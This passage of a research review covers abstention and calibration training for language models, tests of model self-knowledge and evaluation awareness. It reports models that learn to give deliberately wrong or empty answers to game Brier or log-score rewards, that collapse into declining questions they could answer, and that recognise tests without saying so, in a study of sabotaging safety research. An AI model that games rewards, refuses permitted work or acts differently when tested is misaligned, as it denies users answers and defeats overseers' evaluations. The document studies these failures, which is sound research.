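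### Testing the collapse on real models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions in three separate runs. They chose a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points, and they used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer.

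They then measured this probability on 500 easy questions kept out of training. The median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

The reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed it in a control run and left the rest of the training unchanged, the median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was zero and the pull back toward the original model was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

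The larger Qwen2.5-7B started from a different baseline, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to decline, compared with 91% when it wasn't. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered. This was a single run, but it suggests that the collapse isn't always permanent. Few developers would keep training for that long after a collapse, and the other runs in this section lasted between 20 and about 100 steps.

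Che and colleagues built the training mix to lose points, so these experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model but don't measure how often it happens in practice. The forced choice in the first token is also unlike most training, where a model can reason before declining in its own words.

### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by no longer rewarding abstention. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence. It earns points for being right and for a good Brier score. After training, ordinary software compares the reported confidence with a chosen threshold and withholds any answer below it.

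The confidence report can't collapse in the same way because the model always gives one. If the true chance of being right is q and the model reports c, the push on the report is 2(q − c). A model that reports 10% when it is right 90% of the time is pushed upward by 1.6, however long it has been reporting 10%. Che and colleagues gave correctness twice the weight of the Brier score so that the model couldn't increase its reward by giving deliberately wrong answers.

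In the simulation with a penalty of 4.5 and a strong signal of difficulty, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions. The model trained to abstain answered none, while the one trained to report confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the available score. With the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

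These results are better evidence against collapse than for self-knowledge. A simple classifier computed the confidence from the model's hidden state after the model had read the question, before there was an answer to check. The training questions came from one easy group and one hard group, so the classifier could do fairly well just by telling the two apart. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested confidence stated in words, which is what most metacognition benchmarks measure.

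### Four penalties on the same math problems

A second experiment varied the penalty and let the model respond more freely. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model had to finish with either a number or "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of the answers it gave were correct, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.34. Below this critical penalty, answering has the higher expected reward. They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties and then tested it on 500 other problems, 2% of which it had abstained on before training.

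| Penalty | Multiple of critical penalty | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1/4 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Eight successes don't prove that its chance of solving any one problem was above 90%, since a model with an 85% chance would succeed eight times in a row about a quarter of the time. But its chance is very unlikely to have been below 90% on all of them. The model had mostly learned that answering lowers its expected reward, and it declined even when answering would have raised it.

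At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the average comparison predicts the same outcome, yet the model kept answering 94% of the problems. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that the reward pushes the model toward abstaining, but each right answer also makes it better at math. If its accuracy passes the threshold before its answers become too rare, answering starts to earn more reward than abstaining. At this penalty, accuracy on the problems it attempted passed 75% within 40 steps. With the highest penalty, it reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, short of the 90% it needed. Answers had nearly disappeared by step 50 in one run and step 80 in the other.

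Accuracy on attempted problems could also rise because the model skips the hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this using the lowest penalty, under which the model hardly ever abstained. Accuracy also rose to 79% in that case, so most of the improvement probably came from better math.

These results fit the analysis by Che and colleagues. Their condition that answering everything must lose points is the same comparison between average accuracy and the threshold. The results also show that the collapse can happen without a forced choice in the first token. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so normalization didn't cause the collapse. But they ran the two middle penalties only once each, and in their other experiments, runs near the threshold sometimes ended differently when only the random seed changed. The exact location of the boundary is therefore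 less certain than the contrast between the lowest and highest penalties.

A developer who wants a high penalty could start with a low one and raise it once the model's accuracy has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried a similar schedule on logic puzzles, where it prevented most of the collapse, but they didn't try it on abstention.

### Search agents with and without a head start

Other researchers report training that makes models more selective without stopping them from answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case because only some of its training runs collapsed. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often in several steps. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0 and an abstention earned a fixed amount between 0 and 1. This is the same rule in another form. With an abstention reward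 of 0.2, for instance, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 20%.

Some runs began with reinforcement learning, and others with a supervised phase in which the model imitated 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Starting point | Abstention reward | Right, of all questions | Declined | Right, of those answered |
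|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervised phase | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No supervised phase | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Supervised phase | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Supervised phase | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Supervised phase | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Supervised phase | Set per question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Without the supervised phase, a reward of just 0.05 made the model decline almost everything. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to laziness, since writing a refusal is much easier than searching. Normalization may explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. If seven responses in a group are wrong and one declines, the abstention's advantage is 2.65 whether it earned 0.05 or 0.5. A model that hasn't yet learned to search will often produce groups with no right answer, and in those groups abstaining always earns the highest reward. The model then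 stops searching and never reaches the 49.3% accuracy it could have learned to achieve.

The supervised phase gave the model enough skill to avoid this, but that can't be the whole explanation. With an abstention reward of 0.8, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The model was right 53% of the time after the supervised phase, so if the training questions were about as difficult, answering everything would have scored lower than abstaining on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison would predict a collapse, yet the model declined only 44.1% of the questions and became more accurate on the rest.

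One plausible reason is that a search agent decides whether to answer after seeing its search results. A page that contains the answer is strong evidence about that question, so the model can learn to abstain only when the search fails. In the theory's terms, its decisions on different questions then no longer depend on one shared tendency to answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, low average accuracy is a warning sign of collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

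Their own method sets the abstention reward separately for each question. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent gets the question right, and then calculate

abstention reward = 1 − (success rate)^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The best results came with γ = 0.2. Abstaining then earns about 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. A further correction lowers the reward whenever the model declines more questions in a batch than these rates would suggest, and raises it when the model declines fewer.

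This correction directly opposes a collapse, so we can infer little about what the model learned from the fact that it kept answering. The rewards per question are more interesting, because the model can learn from them which questions it tends to get wrong. It still has to recognize similar questions in a new test, and it appears to have done so fairly well. Compared with a model trained without an abstention reward, it declined to answer 18 percentage points more of the questions but got only 2.3 points fewer right.

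### TIAR and Abstain-R1

*TIAR* also adjusts the value of abstaining to each question, but it calculates the success rate from the group of eight responses that GRPO has sampled. If one response is right, three are wrong and four abstain, the success rate among the answers is 25%, and the method adds 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the advantage of each abstention. At a success rate of 75%, it would subtract 0.5.

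*TIAR* makes this adjustment after normalization. Changing the reward itself would alter the group's average and standard deviation, and so weaken the signal from rare right answers to hard questions. In a test of changing the reward directly, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL.

The gains over TruthRL are small. *TIAR* has the higher F1 on 17 of 31 datasets, and if each dataset were a coin toss, it would win at least 17 about 36% of the time. The paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but this is true only if ties count as wins and a win with either model is enough. Each result comes from one training run, and the runs seem noisy. Accuracy on FreshQA was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55% with adjustments of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 times full strength.

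TruthRL and *TIAR* both use a penalty of one, which partly explains why they avoided a collapse. Normalization can't lower the effective penalty when it is already one, and a model needs to be right only half the time for answering to be worthwhile. Che and colleagues add that these methods may have trained on questions where answering everything didn't lose points. That is hard to judge for *TIAR*, which doesn't give the models' initial accuracy on its 656 training questions but describes many of them as beyond the models' knowledge. *TIAR* trained for only 20 steps, but other models collapsed in ten.

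*Abstain-R1* differs more from the three-way rule because its reward depends on whether the question has an answer. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems, after a supervised phase that includes examples of good abstentions. The rewards below leave out a point for correct formatting.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
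| Answerable problem | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable problem | Not possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation of what is missing |

A model that declined every question would average between −0.61 and −0.40 points, while one that answered every question could never score below zero, so the scoring does not push a model toward declining everything. *Abstain-R1* reports that the trained model improved greatly over the original on unanswerable questions and kept its performance on answerable ones.

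But the reward also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. If a problem is answerable and the model can't solve it, a wrong guess loses no points and "I don't know" loses one. The training rewards recognizing flawed questions, a skill Wagner found to be largely separate from recognizing one's own errors. A model trained this way could do much better on a benchmark of unanswerable questions while becoming less willing to say it doesn't know.

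### Does the model decline what it would have got wrong?

A fuller version of Ling and colleagues' rerun can distinguish self-knowledge from learned caution. The trained model takes a set of new questions twice, first with the option to abstain and then without it. The researcher compares how often the model abstained on questions it later got right with how often it abstained on those it got wrong.

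Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right when it has to answer them all, and declines 200 when it has the choice. If it has only learned caution, it would have got about 140 of those 200 right, and its accuracy on the other 800 will still be about 70%. If it would have got 150 of the 200 wrong, its accuracy on the other 800 rises to 81%.

The forced answers should come from the trained model, because training alone can improve accuracy. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs with the lowest penalty, accuracy on attempted problems rose from about 71% to 79% with almost no abstaining. Someone who looked only at that accuracy might have credited the improvement to self-knowledge.

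The collapsed models fail this test. When Che and colleagues forced their model to answer, it was right at least 94% of the time on the easy questions it had been declining. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the problems their model declined with how often it had solved them before training. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. It was therefore somewhat selective, but it still answered 89% of the problems it had found difficult.

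The search agents look better on a rougher version of the test. With no reward for abstaining, about 56% of their answers were right, so if the extra abstentions were random, about 56% of them should have replaced right answers. With a fixed abstention reward of 0.2, the share was about 28% (accuracy fell 6.4 points while abstention rose 22.7 points). With rewards set per question, it was about 13%. These figures compare separately trained models, so some of the difference may come from better searching, but random abstention is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

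Even a model that passes the test may be judging how hard the question is in general rather than whether it can answer it, especially if rewards based on past success have taught it to decline certain topics. A stricter test would compare the model with others of similar accuracy and focus on the questions where they disagree. If the model declines a question that most of the others get right, and answers wrongly when forced to, the question's general difficulty is a poor explanation for why it declined.

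## Does training on calibration teach self-knowledge?

Rewarding a model for reporting its confidence, rather than for abstaining, avoids the collapse that Che and colleagues produced. Several teams have trained models in this or a similar way, and the models then predicted their own errors better, often on subjects the training didn't cover. But a model could do this by learning which questions most models get wrong, without knowing anything particular about itself.

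### Why RLCR also rewards right answers

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) is the method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1.

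If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it does not have this effect. It subtracts −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and neither penalty has an upper limit. Reporting 1% confidence in a right answer loses 4.6 points, and reporting lower confidence loses more. The table compares honest attempts under the two rules with a deliberately wrong answer.

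| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, squared error | Honest attempt, log score | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |

Under the log score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores better on average by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Increasing the reward for right answers lowers this threshold, but never to zero. Even if a right answer earned 5 points, the model would still score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer when its chance of being right was less than about 2%.

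Limiting the penalty isn't enough, because its weight also matters. If the squared error counted double, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct would have an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. RLCR weights correctness and squared error equally, which is the heaviest penalty that still makes every honest attempt worthwhile.

Models do learn to fail on purpose when the reward allows it. A model that already answered well, when rewarded only for a good Brier score, ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. Another test used a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with squared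 error got 34.4% right. The prompt had mentioned that an invalid answer with zero confidence was allowed, so this doesn't show that a model would learn to do this without being told. On real questions, the log-score model showed no sign of doing it.

### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared the result with the same model trained only for correctness.

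| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets, trained for correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy, and it improved both calibration and discrimination. Almost all of the gain in discrimination carried over to the other datasets. Transfer was weaker after training on math, with an AUROC of 0.67 on math and 0.60 on other datasets.

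When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both trained models invented a winner. The model trained for correctness reported 100% confidence, while the RLCR model wrote that the name it had given wasn't well known in the field and reported 25%.

The overall level of confidence transferred less well than its ordering. The RLCR model got 12% of the questions right on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. If it was almost always overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61% respectively, a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy.

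On CommonsenseQA, the wrong model had the better ECE, much as ECE earlier made Model A look better than it was. The model trained for correctness had an ECE of only 0.09 because it was always confident and the questions happened to be easy, but its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the other model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

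The researchers also trained a second model to read the first one's solutions and predict which were right. The second model had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, close to RLCR's 0.69, and on math it beat RLCR by 0.78 to 0.67. So on familiar material, a model can predict another model's errors well from its written solutions. On new datasets, the second model's AUROC fell below 0.60.

### Later training studies

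In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the stated penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. They put a different threshold in each training prompt and used the matching penalty as the reward. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

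So they had the model report a confidence instead, and software used it to decide whether to answer or abstain at each threshold. They rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, where t is the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward for a confidence of p is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. This is the RLCR reward, so training on squared error is equivalent to training on every threshold at once.

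Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math. Their main measure is how much the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds for abstaining, improves on the ratio when the model answers everything. On a hard math test, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and about 1.2 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

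They conclude that calibration is a transferable skill, separate from accuracy. The math result supports this better than the SimpleQA result, because a low calibration error doesn't show that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained for discrimination directly. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. Their measure applies the d' formula to the rates at which the model says "yes" for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong. A model that said "yes" for 69% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong would score 1.

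They trained with an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and shifts the model's weights toward those of the best copies. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether the answer was right. When they rewarded only the match, the model again learned to fail on purpose, answering "I don't know" to every trivia question.

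With both rewards, the d' of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). It also rose on three other trivia datasets, for example from 0.34 to 0.84 on Natural Questions. The trained model was also better at saying "I don't know" in a format it had not seen in training, where a single prompt allowed that answer.

Park and colleagues also tested an existing method that trains a model's confidence to match its accuracy. On the same 3B model, it cut ECE from 73.3% to 2.1% but raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for their own method. A developer can therefore remove nearly all of a model's calibration error while teaching it very little about which answers are wrong.

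After training in English, a smaller model got better at distinguishing the Chinese questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its threshold for saying "yes" did not transfer. Its d', which measures this discrimination, rose from 0.08 to 0.29 on the Chinese questions. But its accuracy on them was 5.9%, and the published figures imply that it claimed to know the answer to about 97% of them.

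Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system before attempting it. They had each model try every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve, then rewarded decisions that matched those results. Because training might change what the model could solve, they measured its ability again afterwards and judged its decisions against the new results.

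On math, this raised the macro-F1 of Qwen3-4B's decisions from 0.51 to 0.80 without reducing its ability to solve problems. Supervised training on the bare labels left the same model with 13% of its original performance. Models trained on math or science also made better decisions about programming problems, with macro-F1 rising from 0.41 to 0.63 in the best case for Qwen3-4B. Transfer from math to science was weaker, raising the same model's macro-F1 from 0.42 to 0.51.

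Yang and colleagues checked whether the models were just recognizing which benchmark a math problem came from. They shuffled the models' decisions among problems from the same source, which preserves any advantage gained from knowing the source. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points higher than the shuffled ones, so the models were also judging individual problems.

### Hard for me or hard for everyone?

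None of these results requires a model to know how it differs from other models. Suppose two models take the same test of 1,000 questions. Both get the same 600 easy questions right and the same 200 hard ones wrong. The other 200 are contested: the first model gets 100 of them right, and the second gets the other 100 right. Suppose also that the first model can tell from a question's general difficulty which group it belongs to, but has no idea which contested questions it can answer. It reports 100% confidence on the easy questions, 0% on the hard ones and 50% on the contested ones.

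The first model has an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.98. These scores would be extraordinary for a real model, but the second model could get them too by reporting the same confidence as the first on every question. On the 200 contested questions, where self-knowledge would make a difference, the first model's AUROC is 0.50.

A model could pick up such a sense of difficulty from the text it was first trained on, and a calibration reward might then teach it to use that sense when reporting confidence. Park and colleagues recognize this problem and compare it to people reporting low confidence on anything that looks difficult, whatever they know.

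### Twenty models with much the same doubts

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge specific to each model. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no when asked if they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, math and scientific programming. They separately tested whether the models could answer those questions.

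Their factor analysis measures how well a single scale explains all the replies. Models differ in how readily they say "yes", which can hide agreement about which questions are harder. The method therefore assumes that each model has an underlying level of confidence on each question and says "yes" when that level is above its own cutoff. It estimates how closely these levels agree for each pair of models, and then how much of the variation one shared factor can explain.

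On general-knowledge questions from the original SQuAD dataset, one factor shared across the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. Moran and Whiting interpret this factor as a shared sense of difficulty, with the models differing mainly in their cutoffs. The factor was weaker on the other factual and legal questions. The math and programming results didn't fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

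The pairwise comparison tests self-knowledge more directly. If models know their own strengths, a model that says it can answer certain questions should do better on them than a model that says it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad math problems.

Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. A strong model that usually says "yes" will tend to beat a weak one that usually says "no", although neither can predict which particular questions it will get right. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except one.

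The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the average was 0.072 and persisted among models of similar accuracy. Nearly all of it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. In pairs where both did, the correlation was not statistically significant. Inspection showed that many reasoning models had solved the problem while considering whether they could, then reported the outcome.

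The models' replies about their own abilities also predicted their results poorly. Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used the share of "yes" replies to predict its results. In six of seven comparisons, the average reply of all the models predicted those results better. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.62 using its own replies and 0.75 using the average.

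### What the comparison could miss

Moran and Whiting's method may be too coarse to detect modest self-knowledge. In the main analysis, they asked each model each question only once and accepted only yes or no, so a model that is 55% sure looks the same as one that is 95% sure. They acknowledge that this hides variation on uncertain questions, which matter most here.

The outcomes are noisy too. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a problem and only one succeeds, the difference is luck, which self-knowledge can't predict. When models have similar accuracy, luck probably explains a good share of the questions where their results differ. This limits how high the correlation could go, so a value near zero is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Measuring each model's success rate over many attempts would reduce this noise.

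The consensus has a similar advantage, because averaging 20 models removes much of the noise in any one of them. It could predict better than a model's own replies even if those replies contained some private information. A better test would add the model's own replies to the consensus and measure whether the prediction improves.

Moran and Whiting's definition also excludes anything a model learns by attempting the problem, which makes sense if the aim is to find direct awareness of one's abilities. But a student who tries an exercise and gets stuck has learned something about what she can do, and RLCR trains the confidence a model states after an attempt. Moran and Whiting's results don't show that models are equally poor at judging answers they have already given.

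Finally, they didn't train the models for self-assessment. Their findings suggest what ordinary training produces, but not what calibration training could add.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Transfer to a new subject rules out some shortcuts. A model that had only memorized which trivia topics it was bad at would gain nothing on programming problems. But a sense of which problems are hard in general should also transfer, since long, intricate problems are hard in both programming and math. Yang and colleagues found that one of their models chose to attempt 91% of the easiest problems in a new math dataset and 6% of the hardest. A model could produce this pattern either by knowing its own limits or just by recognizing hard problems.

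The partial transfer of RLCR's confidence doesn't show whether the training taught self-knowledge either. A model that ranks questions by general difficulty still has to learn how its own accuracy relates to that ranking, and because the relation could change between subjects, the model could be miscalibrated on new ones. A model with real but imperfect self-knowledge could be miscalibrated in the same way.

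Teaching a model new facts gives a sharper test, because other models won't know them. Park and colleagues taught a small model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. If the two halves are equally hard, the model can't use general difficulty to tell which half it has learned. It could still use familiarity, since it has seen the taught questions before, but familiarity is at least information about the model itself.

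The reported d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the other published figures make this hard to accept. The model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, so if it had always said "no" when asked whether it knew the answer, it would have been right about itself on 48.91% of them. It was actually right on 48.97%. If all three figures describe the same questions, the model must have claimed to know the answer to fewer than one question in a thousand. A d' based on so few "yes" replies would mean little, and a model that almost always denies knowing the answer, yet answers about half the questions correctly, wouldn't have shown much self-knowledge. The design is worth repeating with graded confidence.

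Yang and colleagues have the best evidence for knowledge specific to a model. They compared their models' decisions on 722 programming problems with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. Each model attempted every problem 32 times, which greatly reduces the role of luck. They calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for a third.

A model's decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate after accounting for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate after accounting for its own. The decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher in macro-F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems by choosing the ones hardest for OLMoE.

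Unlike the reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's study, these models probably weren't solving the problems before deciding. On math, their decisions took about 150 tokens on average, including the explanation. When Yang and colleagues had models state the decision before explaining it, the results were similar in the three settings they tried.

But one comparison model is a poor measure of general difficulty. OLMoE is small and comes from a different family, so its results may be only weakly related to what is hard for Qwen models. If both Qwen models struggle with a type of problem that OLMoE handles well, knowing that this type is hard for models like Qwen would look like self-knowledge in this test. A stronger test would use the average success rate of many models, including close relatives with similar accuracy.

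Yang and colleagues swapped decisions about which problems to attempt between models of different sizes from the same family. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model used decisions trained for the 8-billion-parameter one, the share of problems it attempted exceeded its accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when it used its own. This shows that training taught each model roughly how often it succeeds. It doesn't show that the models knew which problems they would solve, because the same result would appear if they ranked problems on the same difficulty scale and differed only in where they set the cutoff.

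The evidence suggests that calibration training teaches models a good deal about difficulty and about their own average performance. It may also teach them something about their particular strengths, but so far only the OLMoE comparison clearly supports this, and the effect is modest.

### Is shared knowledge of difficulty useful?

Calibration training is often enough for someone who uses a single model. To decide which answers to check, they need accurate probabilities, whether those come from the model's introspection or from its experience with similar questions. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind consider only what a system can do, and by that standard the improvement in calibration is real as long as it holds up on new tasks.

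A general sense of difficulty can also be enough for passing hard questions to a stronger model. Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B choose which math problems to send to a model with 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was 69% when the small model answered everything, 80% when it chose which problems to send, and 72% when it sent the same number at random. The small model needed to spot problems that were too hard for it, which it could do with a general sense of difficulty and a suitable cutoff.

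This kind of confidence would not help a user choose between models of similar ability. If two models report low confidence on the same questions, the user can't tell from their confidence which one to trust when they disagree. A company that sends each question to whichever model reports the highest confidence would be relying on differences that Moran and Whiting could barely detect.

General difficulty is also a poor guide to a model's unusual weaknesses. Suppose adapting a model to a company's products makes it forget some basic chemistry. Questions on that chemistry still look easy, so a model that bases its confidence only on how hard a question looks will be highly confident in its wrong answers. An ordinary benchmark contains few such questions, so the model's average score would hardly show the problem.

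## Can models tell that their self-knowledge is being tested?

Nearly all the evidence that calibration training works comes from benchmark questions. The trained models might be just as careful with users, or careful only when a prompt looks like a test. The second possibility would require evaluation awareness.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. They show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test, they search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or they train a probe on its hidden states. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

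### Asking the model

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. It had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study, a measure of how well a model separates test transcripts from real ones, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

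Li and colleagues updated the method for newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They add a question to the end of each transcript, such as whether the output will go to a user or to a grader. For each model, they use a fifth of the transcripts to pick the questions that work best, up to five from a list of 20. A transcript's score is the share of these questions that the model answers with "test".

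Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of three companies had a higher AUROC than the company's older ones, though Anthropic's newest was also its largest. If a model's scores for tests and for real conversations formed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 would recognize about 54% of tests while mistaking 5% of real conversations for tests.

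Some of this success may come from differences between the two sets of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agentic. A program that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would have an AUROC of 0.60, far below the models' scores. But finer differences in subject or style could also help the models.

Scores also vary with the model that wrote the transcript. Every judge model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writing model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with another model's text didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing tests with real conversations from the same family of models as the judge.

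The wording of the question matters even more in some cases. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of transcripts from a coding benchmark and a benchmark of professional tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers may be sensible, because a benchmark can contain a task that someone once needed done.

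Asking a model directly doesn't show whether it would have thought about tests without the question. AUROC partly addresses this problem because it stays the same if the question raises suspicion equally for every transcript, but it doesn't help if the question mainly raises suspicion about ambiguous ones. This work also hasn't checked whether models answer honestly, and a model could hide its awareness by deliberately answering badly.

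Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would recognize spontaneously. That seems right only if the model performs as well as it can and the questions suit it. In their experiments, a fixed set of questions chosen for GPT-4.1 lowered other models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

### Looking for remarks about tests

A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. Developers count these remarks, usually with the help of another model. This method can detect that a model recognizes a test without being asked, but it misses cases where the model doesn't put that recognition into words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of these remarks in the developer's safety tests with the rate in real use, and cautions that a lack of remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware.

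Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model's silence about being tested can be misleading. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
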